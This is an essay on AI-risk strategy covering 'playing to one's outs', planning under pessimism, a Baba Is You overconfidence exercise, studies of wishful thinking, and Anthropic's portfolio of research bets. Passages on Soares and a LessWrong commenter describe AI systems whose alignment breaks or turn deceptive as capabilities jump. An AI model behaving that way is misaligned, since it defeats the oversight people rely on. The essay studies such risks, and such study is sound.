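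Software security is one of his examples. A superintelligent AI could exploit any flaw in a program, so reliable security more or less requires software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. Producing such proofs on a large enough scale requires AI, and steerable superintelligence would help provide this defence. He makes a similar point about conflict over resources, which could become less fierce if countries recognised that AI could make those resources abundant.

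With linked conditions, each probability has to take account of the successes before it:

P(success) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Suppose steerable superintelligence is the first condition, still with a probability of 0.1, and achieving it raises the probabilities of the others from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8. The total is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8%, nearly five times the earlier figure. Work on the first condition also becomes much more valuable, because raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.2 now adds 4.8 percentage points instead of 1.

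This is a good answer to anyone who multiplies a long list of small probabilities and concludes that success is practically impossible. Drexler worries that people ignore scenarios with several unprecedented successes in a row because they sound unrealistic, even though avoiding disaster may require one. He recommends looking for these scenarios by starting from success and working backwards to what it would require.

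Ladish goes too far when he calls odds a matter for spectators. He writes that someone working on problem X can assume solutions to Y and Z, because every successful future contains all three. This is correct within the futures he supposes, but it doesn't change the 10% chance of getting steerable superintelligence in the first place. A participant choosing between two options also still needs some idea of which is more likely to work.

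The links between conditions may also be harmful. Drexler's list includes the risk that superintelligence speeds up arms races. Suppose steerable superintelligence raised the probability of the second condition to 0.6, but the rivalry it caused lowered that of the third, international stability, from 0.5 to 0.15. The joint probability would be 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.9%, slightly worse than when the conditions were independent.

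Steerable superintelligence is necessary only if somebody is going to build superintelligence. People who campaign for a halt think this can still be prevented, at least for a long time. If they are right, Drexler's starting assumption leaves out some worlds where catastrophe can still be avoided.

### Outs nobody has thought of

Joe Collman, replying under Ladish's post, objected that people facing AI, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. An apparent out might not be one, and the outs a person can think of might be a small fraction of those that exist. Someone who plays to the few they know will feel as though they are playing to all of them, and may ruin other outs without noticing. Collman gave the example of buying time. Bad ways to do that are easy to think of, and some of them look rational to a person who has unknowingly assumed that nobody else on Earth will find another approach.

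Yudkowsky had argued that a good surprise was more likely than the success of any particular scheme. Collman argues that even a planner who has correctly identified one out can do more harm than good by closing off several others.

Another commenter pointed out that one of a player's outs may be that the position is less bad than it looks. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a Magic player's opponent has a strong hand and a 20% chance that the hand is weaker than it seems. Against a strong hand, ordinary play always loses, and a desperate play wins only if the right card comes, which happens 5% of the time. Against a weak hand, ordinary play wins 50% of the time and the desperate play wins 10%. Overall, the desperate play wins 4 + 2 = 6% of games, and ordinary play wins 10%. A player who is certain that the opponent has a strong hand will compare 5% with 0% and choose the desperate play,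 even though ordinary play wins more often overall.

Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find, but said that anyone trying to add "dignity" faces the same difficulty. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have worked out what the outs were and played to them. Yudkowsky expected survivors to have used something they hadn't chosen in advance. Neither has much evidence for his view.

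People can badly misjudge even the outs they know about, as a more recent example shows. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 series of posts on AI strategy, describes plans that depended on Anthropic having some of the best AI models in the world. People had come to doubt these plans, but by 2026 Anthropic was widely considered a match for OpenAI despite having less computing power, and the plans looked much more plausible. Anyone who had ruled them out would have done so too early, though this doesn't show that the plans would prevent a catastrophe.

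Collman's objection still holds, and Ladish already concedes much of it by advising people to spend most of their time searching. It is harder to say what people should do while they have no outs. One commenter compared them to programmers who don't know where the bugs are and tidy up the whole codebase. The commenter argued that "dignity" is a better guide than the chance of survival, because people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave that chance at zero. The commenter acknowledged that the argument depends on this claim.

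The claim is believable when a careful, honest plan is compared with a slapdash one, but less so when two competent projects are competing for the same money. People may also confuse dignity with respectability, and the commenter warned that it had to mean behaving sanely and caring about survival, not avoiding a fuss. Tidying up is probably the best policy for someone with no idea what an out would look like. Once people know something about what outs would require, Ladish's practice of working on those requirements gives them more guidance.

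### Whether an out is worth its cost

A Magic player can ignore how much they sacrifice for an out, because any win is better than any loss. A commenter on Ladish's post objected that life often isn't like that. A drastic action that caused a lot of pain might be worth taking if it raised humanity's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but might not be if it raised it by only 0.02 points. Someone playing to their outs would take the action in both cases if it were the best out available.

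Poker would have been a better model here, since a poker player can fold. Ladish replied to worries about extreme plans by saying that most of them are stupid and unlikely to work. The commenter thought this reply missed the point, which is whether the plans most likely to succeed are the extreme ones when no plan has a high chance.

By the arithmetic Gowers used, raising the chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points saves more than 1.6 million lives in expectation, which would justify very large sacrifices. But nobody can estimate such a small effect reliably. If there is a 1% chance that the action backfires and lowers the chance of survival by 3 points, the expected loss is 0.03 points, which is more than the gain. If the improvement were 2 points, the same chance of backfiring would hardly matter.

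Pessimists can overlook this because they feel they have nothing to lose. In a discussion of a Californian AI bill on *Raemon's Shortform*, a running thread by one of LessWrong's administrators, someone described the current state of AI development as basically the worst case. Another commenter called this a dangerous way to think, since it rules out the possibility of making things worse. Even for a person who puts the chance of doom at 99%, a rise to 99.9% would remove nine-tenths of the remaining chance of avoiding it.

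The cost objection is correct but fairly easy to address. A planner can play to an out and still ask how much it helps, what it costs and how confident anyone can be that it helps at all. Ladish never told people to skip these questions, but people can easily follow the slogan he borrowed from Magic without asking them.

### Reckless and violent acts

The commenters worried most about what a few readers might do. Ladish had written that playing to outs doesn't give anyone permission to carry out bad plans, and that most violent plans are bad. He found it frustrating to have to add this warning, and compared it to writing a post about standing up to bullies and having to remind readers not to murder them. But he agreed that "dignity" was the better word for steering people away from unethical acts.

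One commenter replied that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the alignment problem, so the post might do harm overall if it persuaded a very small number of readers that a dangerous plan was necessary, even if it pushed nearly all the others in a good direction. Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern. He offered some reassurance that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example isn't very comforting, because the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

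An attacker can also fail completely and still damage the cause. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a second attack, with gunfire, followed within three days. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the first attack. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had recently written about fears that AI would lead to human extinction (Semafor, *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI*, 2026).

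Groups that warn about AI then had to say that they were not involved in the attack. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute, who condemned all violence and intimidation. PauseAI, a campaign group, said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". These reports don't link the suspect to Ladish's phrase, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry that a few frightened people might turn to violence, whatever the strategy is called.

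Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), argues that unlawful violence isn't an out, even for people who are desperate. If one company closed, its researchers would go elsewhere and its rivals would buy the chips. If one researcher never made a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He writes that stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, slightly later. He also says that movements committed to nonviolence achieve their aims more often, because violent ones lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

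This is a better answer than saying that violent people are incompetent, because it would hold even if an attack went as planned. A short delay could have some value, since an unknown out might appear in the meantime, but an attack risks the public support that any law or treaty needs, in return for a delay that might last only weeks. Even if we ignore how wrong it is to attack people, such a plan damages winnable worlds and gains almost nothing.

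Ladish is therefore right that his strategy doesn't justify violence, but the commenters are also right that the phrase "playing to one's outs" does little to discourage it. People have to judge for themselves that violence isn't justified, and those who most need the warning may be the least likely to make that judgement.

### Later uses, and players at cross purposes

Another commenter imagined a hundred people trying to play to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff" that often conflicted. Ladish thought a bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, but he did not address coordination in his reply.

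People have kept using the phrase, for comfort as well as for planning. The highest-scoring page that links to Ladish's post on LessWrong is a 2023 collection of mental-health resources for people worried about AI. Other links come from a 2025 review of what AI could mean for animal welfare, three comments from January, March and April 2026 (the April one scored 94 points), and an August 2026 post about whether there is still time to increase human intelligence.

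A discussion from 2026 shows how two groups can prepare for the same out and still hinder each other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A commenter wrote that the situation was so bad that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely futures "in which we get lucky (i.e., playing to our outs)". The commenter thought the most likely stroke of luck was a sudden rise in political will to slow AI down, and that people needed to have a plan ready that could save them.

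The commenter thought Plan A was inadequate because it restricts large data centres, but researchers might still discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter therefore wanted security clearances for advanced AI research and criminal penalties for spreading the results. Plan A would instead make the ideas public. One of its authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI, though he was open to a stricter plan if there were political will for it and someone could reduce its drawbacks.

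If political will did rise suddenly, one group could tell officials that they must publish AI research, while another could tell them that they must make publishing it a crime. Both groups would be relying on the same out, so agreeing on an out isn't enough to coordinate them. Arguing beforehand about what to do with it helps, as this exchange did. But the coordination objection still stands, because playing to an out gives people no method for settling such disagreements.

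The same exchange shows how a plan for a known out can depend on an unknown one. Someone asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both had the efficient method and kept it from everyone else. The commenter put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95% even then, and thought secrecy was mainly useful for delaying the discovery, which would give someone more time to find a miracle. If the chance of enough political will were 10% and the delay then gave a 5% chance of a miracle, the plan would have a 0.5% chance of working. The commenter didn't expect to guess what the miracle would be, but offered space aliens as a possibility.

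## A planning experiment with a puzzle game

Yudkowsky had only his own experience to support his complaint that people keep adopting convenient assumptions. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, described a small exercise in which he watched people adopt such assumptions.

The exercise used Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules appear on the screen as blocks of words. A row reading "wall is stop" makes walls solid, and a player who pushes one of those words out of line can walk through them. People normally learn a level by moving things around to see what happens, but Arnold required participants to write a complete plan before making any move, give a probability for each step, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. If they didn't know how some part of the level worked, he suggested making two or three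 guesses and planning for each.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels without much trouble before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and started near where they had left off. Each studied their level for a while, decided it looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and rated that assumption about 70% likely. All three carried out their plans and failed because the assumptions were false.

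Each participant then made another assumption. They said they wouldn't have thought it likely if the level hadn't seemed unsolvable without it, and they again gave it a 70% chance of being true. Those plans failed, and so did the plans in a third round. Only one participant showed any sign of learning, when he remarked that he had been wrong before and lowered his estimate to 60%.

### How surprising nine failures are

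A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The probability that nine independent, calibrated forecasts of 70% would all be wrong is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. If one of the forecasts were 60% instead, the probability would rise only to 2.6 in 100,000.

The forecasts weren't independent, because three people made three each. Repetition by the same person matters less than it seems to, because someone who has just failed should take that into account before giving the next figure. If they still say 70%, they should still be right 70% of the time, so three failures in a row should happen to about 2.7% of such people. A link between the three people would matter more, perhaps because their levels contained the same kind of trap. If they were bound to succeed or fail together, the results would be no more surprising than three failures by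 one person.

Even 2.7% is low enough to suggest that the forecasts were too high, but nine failures can't show what the right figure was. If each assumption had a 20% chance of being true, nine independent ones would all fail 13% of the time. At 10%, they would all fail 39% of the time.

The participants also changed their estimates too little. Suppose a player estimates a 70% chance of success because they succeeded in seven of ten earlier attempts at similar levels. One failure makes the record 7 out of 11, or 64%, and a second makes it 7 out of 12, or 58%. So a drop to 60% would be about right for a player with that much experience. The two newcomers had much less experience and should have lowered their estimates faster.

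### Reaching 70% without wishful thinking

The participants had one respectable reason to raise their estimates, which was that somebody had designed the level to be solvable. Suppose a player at first gives an assumption a 20% chance, and the level can certainly be solved if it is true. If it is false, there is some chance *u* that the level has another solution, which the player hasn't seen. Once the player takes into account that the level is solvable,

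P(assumption is true) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*u*)

The answer is 70% if *u* is 11%, but only 33% if *u* is 50%, so a player who moves from 20% to 70% must be nearly sure that they haven't overlooked a solution. That confidence might be excusable on the first attempt. But when the first assumption turned out to be false, the participants learned that they had overlooked a solution, since the level still had one. They should then have raised their estimate of *u* considerably, but apparently they didn't.

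Someone planning for AI has a weaker excuse, because nobody has guaranteed that alignment can be solved in time. So the fact that a plan is hopeless unless an assumption holds is no evidence for the assumption, and someone who gave it a 20% chance should still give it 20%. In the experiment, people went from supposing an assumption to believing it. Arnold was struck that they said aloud that they wouldn't normally believe it and then rated it as probable anyway.

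### The later groups

Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. One participant forecast a 90% chance of success and then failed. Arnold later tried it with a mixed group of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of whom leaned towards pessimism, and thought they did better overall. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

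A third member of this group, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance of success. All three failed too, but that would happen one time in eight at those odds, so the forecasts may have been reasonable. Bob had expected surprises, but not the kind that came, even though the game was simple and there was plenty of time to think. Bob came away shaken and unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

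The exercise can't show that experience or pessimism protects people from convenient assumptions. The later group differed from the first in both respects, its levels may have been easier or harder, and Arnold describes only three people's results.

The first result has similar problems. It comes from three people, and Arnold described the sessions from memory some months later. He had no control group, such as people who rated the same assumptions without needing them for a plan. The difficulty of the levels could also have caused some of the overconfidence, because people who make unbiased errors can still look overconfident on unusually hard questions. Arnold points out that puzzle designers deliberately make levels counterintuitive, so being misled is more forgivable there than in ordinary life. But a puzzle is mostly clearer and easier than a real scientific problem, and the player finds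 out at once whether the plan worked.

The exercise shows that intelligent people who work on alignment can make this mistake repeatedly, even with immediate feedback, but not how common the mistake is or whether hope caused it.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

To test for an effect of hope, researchers have to assign at random what each person will hope for. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments that had done this for outcomes people couldn't control. In the oldest experiment, children drew cards from packs after learning what share were picture cards. When the share was 10%, almost half the children expected to draw a picture card if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

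Adults showed a smaller effect. In 12 samples with 841 people in total, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it, which is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% of people predicting it. But when people gave a probability or rated their confidence, the effect disappeared in games of chance, where the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations. In contests and other less random events the difference was small, at 0.20, and that figure comes from only five samples.

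A person who knows that half the cards are marked can simply repeat the 50%, but a Baba Is You level has no such figure. So although Arnold's participants gave probabilities, this review may not show that hope had little to do with their mistakes.

Later experiments used events with no stated odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students a close basketball game and stopped the video ten seconds before the end. A coin toss had given each student a team, and they would get a chocolate bar if it won. When asked which team would win, 75.4% picked their own, but only 48.9% did when asked which team was more likely to win. A second experiment, with 314 students and an obstacle race, also found more bias in predictions, and the whole difference came from students whose runner was behind. Of these,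 82.3% predicted that he would win, but only 44.2% said he was more likely to win. Apparently, people can see that their side is losing and still predict that it will win.

The uncertainty in a puzzle comes from ignorance, not chance. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, reports six studies in which people's uncertainty also came partly from ignorance. People's hopes again affected their predictions, and the effect was larger when the evidence was evenly balanced.

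People worried about AI hope to avoid something terrible, which may affect them differently from hoping for chocolate. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns on a screen, some of which might be followed by an electric shock or a loss of money. Across four experiments, the 1,114 participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. The shock experiment also measured participants' confidence, which shifted by a similar amount, so stating probabilities doesn't always remove wishful thinking. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to read. A fifth experiment found no wishful thinking when people stood to gain money instead of losing it.

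Bigger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce the bias in the first three experiments. They did reduce it in the fourth, where people could spend up to 40 seconds counting coloured dots, but mainly among those who worked harder and became more accurate. This is discouraging for alignment research, where people already have strong reasons to be right but often can't get clearer evidence by trying harder.

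Hope seems to affect both how people read evidence and how much of it they demand. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) had 147 people predict the colour of a square picked at random from a two-coloured grid. People needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and more readily took what they saw as favouring it. Similarly, in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) found that 900 people forecasting the 2016 American presidential election changed their beliefs more when new evidence suited the result they wanted. Practice may not remove this bias, since Massey (2011) found that people were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

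Researchers disagree about whether hope distorts probabilities. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports an unsuccessful search for a bias caused by motivation, and argues for experiments that give people all the information they need to make an estimate. Even the positive results show effects too small to explain why someone would give 70% to an assumption they wouldn't normally believe. Hope may have raised the participants' estimates, but overlooking other solutions probably raised them more. The participants may also have been misled by how they chose their assumptions, because anyone who considers ten and keeps the one that seems most plausible will tend to keep one they have overrated, whatever they hope for.

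The research also suggests that people can act on a hope without believing it. According to Park and colleagues' summary, *Behaving Optimistically* found that people often prepared as if the outcome they wanted would happen. A planner may therefore give an assumption a realistic probability and still fail to prepare for it being false.

### Checks on a plan

Arnold has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong. His exercise suggests that the planner should write down each assumption and estimate its probability before working out whether the plan could succeed without it. If the planner has already worked that out, a colleague who hasn't seen the plan could estimate the probability instead. The planner should then count the assumptions, because several that are each fairly likely may be unlikely to all be true, as Yudkowsky warned.

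The most direct answer to "then we're doomed anyway" is to ask what to do if the assumption is false, because any useful reply starts another plan. Arnold also recommends having mentors who disagree with one another, practicing on several kinds of problem, and thinking through everything that has to go right for the research to prevent a catastrophe.

Some of these checks resemble methods that psychologists have tested. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people list reasons for and against each possible answer to a general-knowledge question before saying how sure they were. This became a standard way to reduce overconfidence. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative would help, even if it wasn't the opposite of what the person expected.

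Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, asked people to name two things they didn't know that would help them answer a question. They measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Among 254 students, it was 23.5 points with no prompt, 15.5 when they named unknowns, and 17.2 when they listed reasons for an answer they had rejected, though this last improvement is less certain. In a second test, with 250 adults, naming unknowns cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8 without making people underconfident on subjects where they had been well calibrated.

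But these were trivia questions, and the method works only if people know enough to recognise what they are missing. A person who has never heard of enriched uranium won't list it as an unknown when judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. Bob seems to have been surprised by things he didn't know to list, and a planner in a field as new as alignment might be too.

Putting probabilities on predictions can even backfire. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) asked people to predict sports results or other people's preferences, and had some of them give a probability to every possible outcome. They expected this to make people less confident in their predictions, but across ten preregistered studies it usually made them more confident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. It made no difference whether people gave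 the probabilities before or after their best guess. The studies didn't quite test the check that Arnold's exercise suggests, because nobody's plan depended on the answers, but they are a reason to ask for evidence against an assumption as well as a probability for it.

None of these experiments tested whether the checks improve long-term research plans. Arnold admits that he has no result that clearly shows his training helps. He became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over well to questions he cared about. Writing assumptions down takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it shouldn't make a planner feel much safer.

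### Vaintrob's criticism

Arnold encourages people to work backwards from the goal, because the parts of a Baba Is You level that are easiest to move around often don't help to solve it. Some critics accuse alignment researchers of a similar mistake, choosing problems because they can make progress on them. In January 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob, an AI safety researcher, criticised the enthusiasm for this kind of planning. He strongly disagreed with the idea that people should look for complete plans to make AI safe, because he thought nobody was going to have a good one.

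He thought Arnold's suspicion of people who overrate their ability to plan backwards was reasonable, and he mostly criticised related posts. To him, the obvious lesson of the puzzle was to avoid having to solve complicated problems on the first attempt, not to practise doing so. Scientists notice regularities, develop intuitions and explore. He compared this to chess. Players at his school's chess club stressed the rule against touching pieces while thinking, but strong players in friendly games constantly move the pieces to show each other what might happen.

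Arnold largely agreed. He accepted that real plans would be messy and wouldn't cover every step, but still considered planning essential. He thought researchers should have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. He plans his current round of work in detail, sketches what comes after it, and expects to change course. He also wants nearby goals that provide reasonable feedback, although he noted that Wentworth thought he had wasted time by focusing too much on feedback.

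Vaintrob's advice is better wherever people can fail and try again. If each plan has an independent 20% chance of working, someone who tries ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, however badly they judge their odds. With only one attempt, their chance is 20%, and if they believe it is 70%, they could go ahead when they should have looked for another plan.

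## Research bets and how hard alignment proves to be

Whether researchers can fail and try again depends a lot on how hard alignment is. Nobody knows how hard it is, so anyone who picks a research project is betting partly on the difficulty. In March 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it expected its research to matter most if alignment is hard enough to need serious work but not so hard that the work fails. Anthropic doesn't consider that scenario improbable, but a pessimist who does could choose the same research as a way of playing to an out.

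### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) groups possible scenarios by how hard it will be to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people.

In optimistic scenarios, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Existing methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives the feedback by applying a written set of principles, are largely good enough. The main dangers are misuse, the effects of automation and shifts in power between countries. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or choose its values, so people must not build one.

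The purpose of Anthropic's research would depend on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the research would bring forward the benefits of AI and reduce some near-term harms, and the company might put more effort into helping policymakers. The intermediate cases vary widely. Towards the easier end, Anthropic expects steady progress from refining methods like constitutional AI. Towards the harder end, its best hope is mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals. If alignment is practically impossible, Anthropic would collect evidence of that and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. In a "near-pessimistic" case, those institutions might halt AI progress while researchers work on safety.

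The company calls this a portfolio. It wants better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe a system is, and both have some use in every scenario. For example, if the safety methods kept failing, that would suggest a pessimistic scenario, and good measurements would help convince outsiders of this.

Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. It concludes that people should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

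The post gave no probabilities for its scenarios. When a reader on LessWrong asked for some, an Anthropic researcher declined to give an official set, but said that views inside the company averaged out to roughly uniform because there was little evidence either way. The researcher called an approximately 33% chance of being in a pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for his work on interpretability, drew the same idea as a graph, which Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) reproduces. The horizontal axis shows difficulty, from trivial to impossible, with inventing the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a problem in theoretical computer science that has been unsolved for half a century) in between. Each view of AI safety is a curve over this axis, higher at the levels of difficulty its holders think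 more likely. Two people can agree that a project would succeed if alignment were as hard as Apollo and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one of them puts little probability on that level of difficulty.

### Why the same work may add most in the middle

Suppose a piece of research doubles the odds of success however hard alignment is. On the log-odds scale that Yudkowsky and Christiano favoured, it adds one bit everywhere. The gain in probability still varies a great deal:

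| Difficulty | Probability of this world | Chance of success, without and with the work | Gain in this world | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1/3 | 95% → 97.4% | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Middling | 1/3 | 50% → 66.7% | 16.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Hard | 1/3 | 1% → 2% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

The total gain is 6.7 points, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the middling world. If the chance of success is p, a small step in log odds raises it by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. There is little left to gain when success is nearly certain, and doubling a very small chance still leaves it very small.

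The Anthropic researcher gave much the same reason for the company's priorities, writing that it is relatively easy to do work that might move the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. The reply calls these worlds "relatively optimistic", although a 20% chance of success fits the company's intermediate scenarios better. There were also practical reasons for starting with easy methods. Researchers learn from trying the simplest approach first and moving on when it fails. If the danger in hard worlds is that easy methods seem to work and then fail abruptly, somebody has to build those methods before anyone can study how they fail.

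A pessimist might put 2% on the easy world, 8% on the middling one and 90% on the hard one. With these probabilities in the table, the contributions become 0.05, 1.3 and 0.9 points, and the total falls to about 2.3. The middling world still contributes the most, even though the pessimist thinks it very unlikely. The hard world would contribute more only if it were more than 17 times as likely as the middling one.

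So a pessimist can choose research aimed at middling worlds without believing that alignment is moderately hard. But the choice can change when projects are specialised. Suppose one project doubles the odds of success in easy and middling worlds only, and another quadruples the odds in hard worlds only, raising the chance of success there from 1% to about 3.9%. If the three kinds of world are equally likely, the first project adds 6.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the second adds 1.0. With the pessimist's probabilities, they add 1.4 and 2.6. The pessimist should then choose the research aimed at hard worlds, provided that such research exists and somebody can do it.

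One reader of Anthropic's post added that a full calculation would have to include how neglected each kind of research is. If hundreds of people already work on moderately hard problems, one more may not double anything.

### Why a pessimist may object to the whole bet

Soares doubts that research on today's models would carry over to hard worlds at all. He expects AI systems to become generally capable quite suddenly at some point. Their abilities would then extend to many kinds of new situations but their alignment would not, and many of the properties that had kept them safe would break. He thinks most current research proposals neglect this problem. If he is right, the gain in the hard row of the table should be zero, however much progress researchers make before the jump in capability.

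Safety research might also do harm. Anthropic believes it has to work with models that are among the most capable in existence, or close to them. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how these dangers and methods change as models grow, and Anthropic expects that only large models could provide convincing evidence of danger. But training such models is expensive and puts pressure on competitors. The company acknowledges that its safety research could speed up the use of dangerous technology, and says it has to balance that risk against the benefits.

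A LessWrong commenter argued that this isn't a portfolio, because the parts work against each other. Building larger models quickly is fine in an easy world but very risky in a hard one, where deception might appear abruptly. The commenter pointed to models that got almost no three-digit additions right until they were slightly larger, and then got about 80% right. If nobody can explain or predict jumps like that, the commenter said, people should stop enlarging models until they find out how abilities emerged between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who came back to the discussion in 2026 thought people had missed the opportunity to do this research. The next jump in ability will probably be something hard to define rather than a new skill like multiplying three-digit numbers, which makes such research much harder.

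The table can include this harm. Suppose governments might still agree to stop, which gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving in a hard world. Suppose frontier research doesn't help there and feeds competition that lowers the chance to 8%. With an even split, the research adds 6.4 points in the other worlds and subtracts 0.7 in the hard one. With the pessimist's probabilities, it adds 1.4 and subtracts 1.8, so it does more harm than good.

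This disagreement is about probabilities, because the same project is clearly good on one set of figures and bad on the other. But the harm depends on how likely survival in a hard world would be without the project. If that chance were only 1%, eliminating it would lower the pessimist's overall chance of survival by 0.9 points, less than the 1.4 gained elsewhere. The objection is strongest for people who think that alignment is very hard and that a halt is achievable.

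Anthropic's plan for pessimistic scenarios also relies on a halt, and the commenter thought it was badly underspecified. The company said little about how raising the alarm would work, and a world in which people heed the alarm in time is very similar to one in which it comes too late. If there is a 50% chance that clear evidence appears before a disaster, a 50% chance that the company then recognises and publishes it, and a 20% chance that governments then act, the plan works 5% of the time. That may still be worth having, but it does little to make up for bringing the danger closer.

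The commenter also distrusted the even split. Anthropic may be taking every view seriously, but a less charitable reader would see a company that can answer any objection by pointing to a different world, and always conclude that it should keep building. Yudkowsky's phrase "comfortable improbability" doesn't quite fit, since a one-in-three chance isn't improbable and Anthropic doesn't set the other worlds aside. But an AI developer has an interest in believing that its work is useful, and Anthropic itself wrote that its work on AI might bias its expectations of rapid progress. The best protection would be to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. In its 2023 post, Anthropic promised public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if they met safety standards.

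Another commenter pointed out that even unbiased errors can cause trouble. Suppose building frontier models is harmful overall, and each of five careful organisations has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 67%. The organisations most willing to take the risk will tend to be those whose errors were optimistic.

People disagreed about how much Anthropic had sped up AI development. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but withheld it from the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Some commenters praised this restraint. One gave about a 30% chance that news of Claude had reached OpenAI anyway and encouraged it to develop ChatGPT.

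### Searching under the streetlight

Researchers might end up working on moderately hard problems without doing any of this arithmetic, and Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most have. He compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most of the field works on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would remove an obstacle to human survival.

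His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither acts unreasonably, but over time the field fills up with people like Bob. Something similar can happen when the head of an AI company consults two experts and adopts the safety theory of the one whose views seem to let the company keep racing.

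Wentworth also thinks researchers flinch from hard problems. They glimpse the core difficulty, see no way to start, turn to something easier within seconds, and justify the choice afterwards. They might rely on an assumption because the problem would be impossible without it, a habit Wentworth illustrates with Arnold's Baba Is You exercise. Or they might say that the easier work will help align early AI systems, which can then solve the rest. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because they more often see how to start on the hard problems.

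The selection argument is plausible, and would apply in any field where results are easier to measure than their importance. Wentworth acknowledges that it doesn't show the easy problems are the wrong ones. He mostly assumes they are and refers readers to other essays. The claim about flinching is weaker, since it rests on his impressions of what other people are thinking.

Researchers who do empirical work gave several answers. One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because tractability should affect which problems people work on. The table supports this up to a point, since a problem nobody can make progress on has a gain of zero, however important it is. But the table measures tractability by how far the work raises the chance of survival. Bob can easily write papers about debate, but that doesn't mean they will help.

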